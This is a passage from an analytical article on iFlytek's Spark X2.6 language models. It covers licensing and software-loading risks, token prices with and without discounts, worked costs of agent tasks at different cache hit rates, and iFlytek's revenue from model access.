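Apache 2.0 does not restrict what people use X2.6-4B for, and anyone with the weights can train away its refusals at modest cost. But similar models from Alibaba and Google were already available, so X2.6-4B probably adds little to what a malicious user can do. The more immediate risk seems to be mistakes by agents that honest users have given access to their files.

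Loading X2.6-4B with the Transformers library also carries an ordinary software risk, because SparkLLM tells users on its page to switch on an option that runs code from the model's repository. This is common for new architectures, but an organisation with confidential data should read that code first and keep to the version it has checked. SparkLLM's *Spark-X2.6-4B-GGUF* is an alternative for llama.cpp, which has its own code for the architecture.

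iFlytek may have unpublished test results for the cloud model. China requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, but companies do not normally release the full results.

### Token prices

iFlytek charges separately for new input, cached input and output. The October prices below come from 吕, who took them from the company's price page on launch day, and the September prices from LLM Reference. The last column removes the 40% discount that iFlytek was offering on X2.6.

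| Yuan per million tokens | X2.5, September | X2.5, October | X2.6, October | X2.6 without discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 1.60 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Cached input | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Output | 6.00 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 6.00 |

Customers already paying the October price for X2.5 would pay the same for output on X2.6, 6% less for new input and 43% less for cached input. X2.6's prices include a discount that iFlytek describes as temporary, and without it they would all rise by two-thirds.

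The discount on the older model, X2.5, was smaller than it looks. iFlytek advertised 70% off in October, from which 吕 calculates an original output price of about 12 yuan, but the company had charged 6 yuan when it released the model in September. The launch prices for new and cached input were also half of what the discount implies. iFlytek probably listed the higher prices but sold X2.5 at half price from the first day, in which case few customers, if any, paid 12 yuan.

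### What a long task costs

The price of cached input matters most for agents. Suppose an agent sends 2 million input tokens in total over a long task. At a cache hit rate of 63%, 1.26 million of them are cached and 740,000 are new:

1.26 × 0.08 + 0.74 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77 yuan

At 95.7%, 1.914 million are cached and 86,000 are new:

1.914 × 0.08 + 0.086 × 0.90 ≈ 0.23 yuan

The same calculation for all three sets of prices shows that the hit rate makes more difference than the change of model:

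| Cost of 2 million input tokens, in yuan | 63% hit rate | 95.7% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| X2.5, September prices | 1.49 | 0.60 |
| X2.5, October prices | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| X2.6, October prices | 0.77 | 0.23 |

What a customer pays depends on the hit rate of their own requests, not the company's average, so someone who asks a series of unrelated questions would save very little.

The 40-step code repair from earlier sections would cost about 3.9 yuan at the lower cache hit rate and 1.2 yuan at the higher one, including output. At the higher hit rate, cached input makes up 62% of the cost and output 6%.

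iFlytek passes nearly all of this saving on to the customer. By the earlier estimate, the higher hit rate lets a server with eight 910B chips finish about three times as many repairs in the same time. Even if customers brought enough work to fill that time, the server would earn about 44 yuan an hour, compared with 46 before. This estimate is rough, and a real server would handle many users at once.

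IT之家 writes that X2.6 is cheaper than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but doesn't give DeepSeek's prices. The remark comes directly after the price of cached input, so it may apply only to that price. Which model is cheaper overall would depend on the task. If a rival charged half as much as X2.6 for output, twice as much for cached input and the same for new input, the code repair would cost 60% more with the rival, while a short question with a long answer would cost about half as much. A model with lower prices per token can also cost more if it needs more steps to finish a job.

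### What iFlytek earns from its models

Selling access to models is still a small part of iFlytek's business. 吕 reports that it brought in 385 million yuan in 2025, 263% more than the year before. Growth slowed to about 70% in the first half of 2026, and iFlytek did not give the revenue for that period. If growth stayed at 70% all year, model access would bring in about 650 million yuan in 2026. The whole company's revenue was 18.19 billion yuan in the first nine months alone, so model access probably accounts for less than 3% of the total.

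iFlytek also reports a much larger figure for its "open platform", which earned 3.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 36% more than a year earlier. 吕 points out that this category is broader than access to language models, so it can't stand in for the missing amount.

In the first nine months of 2026, iFlytek's revenue rose by 7%, while its research and development expenses rose by about 21% to 3.85 billion yuan. The company reported a net profit of 22 million yuan, but without one-off items it lost 763 million. It would have to sell about 3.2 billion code repairs at 1.2 yuan each for the revenue, before deducting server costs, to match its research and development expenses for those nine months.

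So the low prices make most sense as a way to attract customers for iFlytek's devices, software and AI projects. IT之家 cites third-party monitoring that ranks iFlytek first in China by the number and value of large-model projects won. A developer who starts with the free 4B model might later pay to use the cloud model for harder tasks, or recommend iFlytek to an employer that needs a complete system. The company says it has 3.2 million large-model developers, 111% more than a year earlier.

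This plan's weakness is that open weights do not tie anyone to iFlytek. SparkLLM advertises that the X2.5 small models work with Codex and Claude Code, the coding tools of OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer can run Spark locally for easy tasks and send the hard ones to another company's model. iFlytek also earns no token revenue from tasks that run on a user's own machine.

It is too early to judge how X2.6 has affected sales, because the latest accounts end on 30 September, three weeks before the launch. The signs since then are modest. Likes for X2.6-4B on Hugging Face rose from 221 just after its release to about 1,080 by late November, and the team was still adding to the model in December. Revenue from the models will rise only if growth in use more than offsets the fall in prices. At September prices and the old hit rate, 2 million input tokens on X2.5 cost 1.49 yuan, compared with 0.23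 yuan on X2.6 at the new hit rate, so iFlytek would need to sell more than six times as many tokens to earn the same amount.
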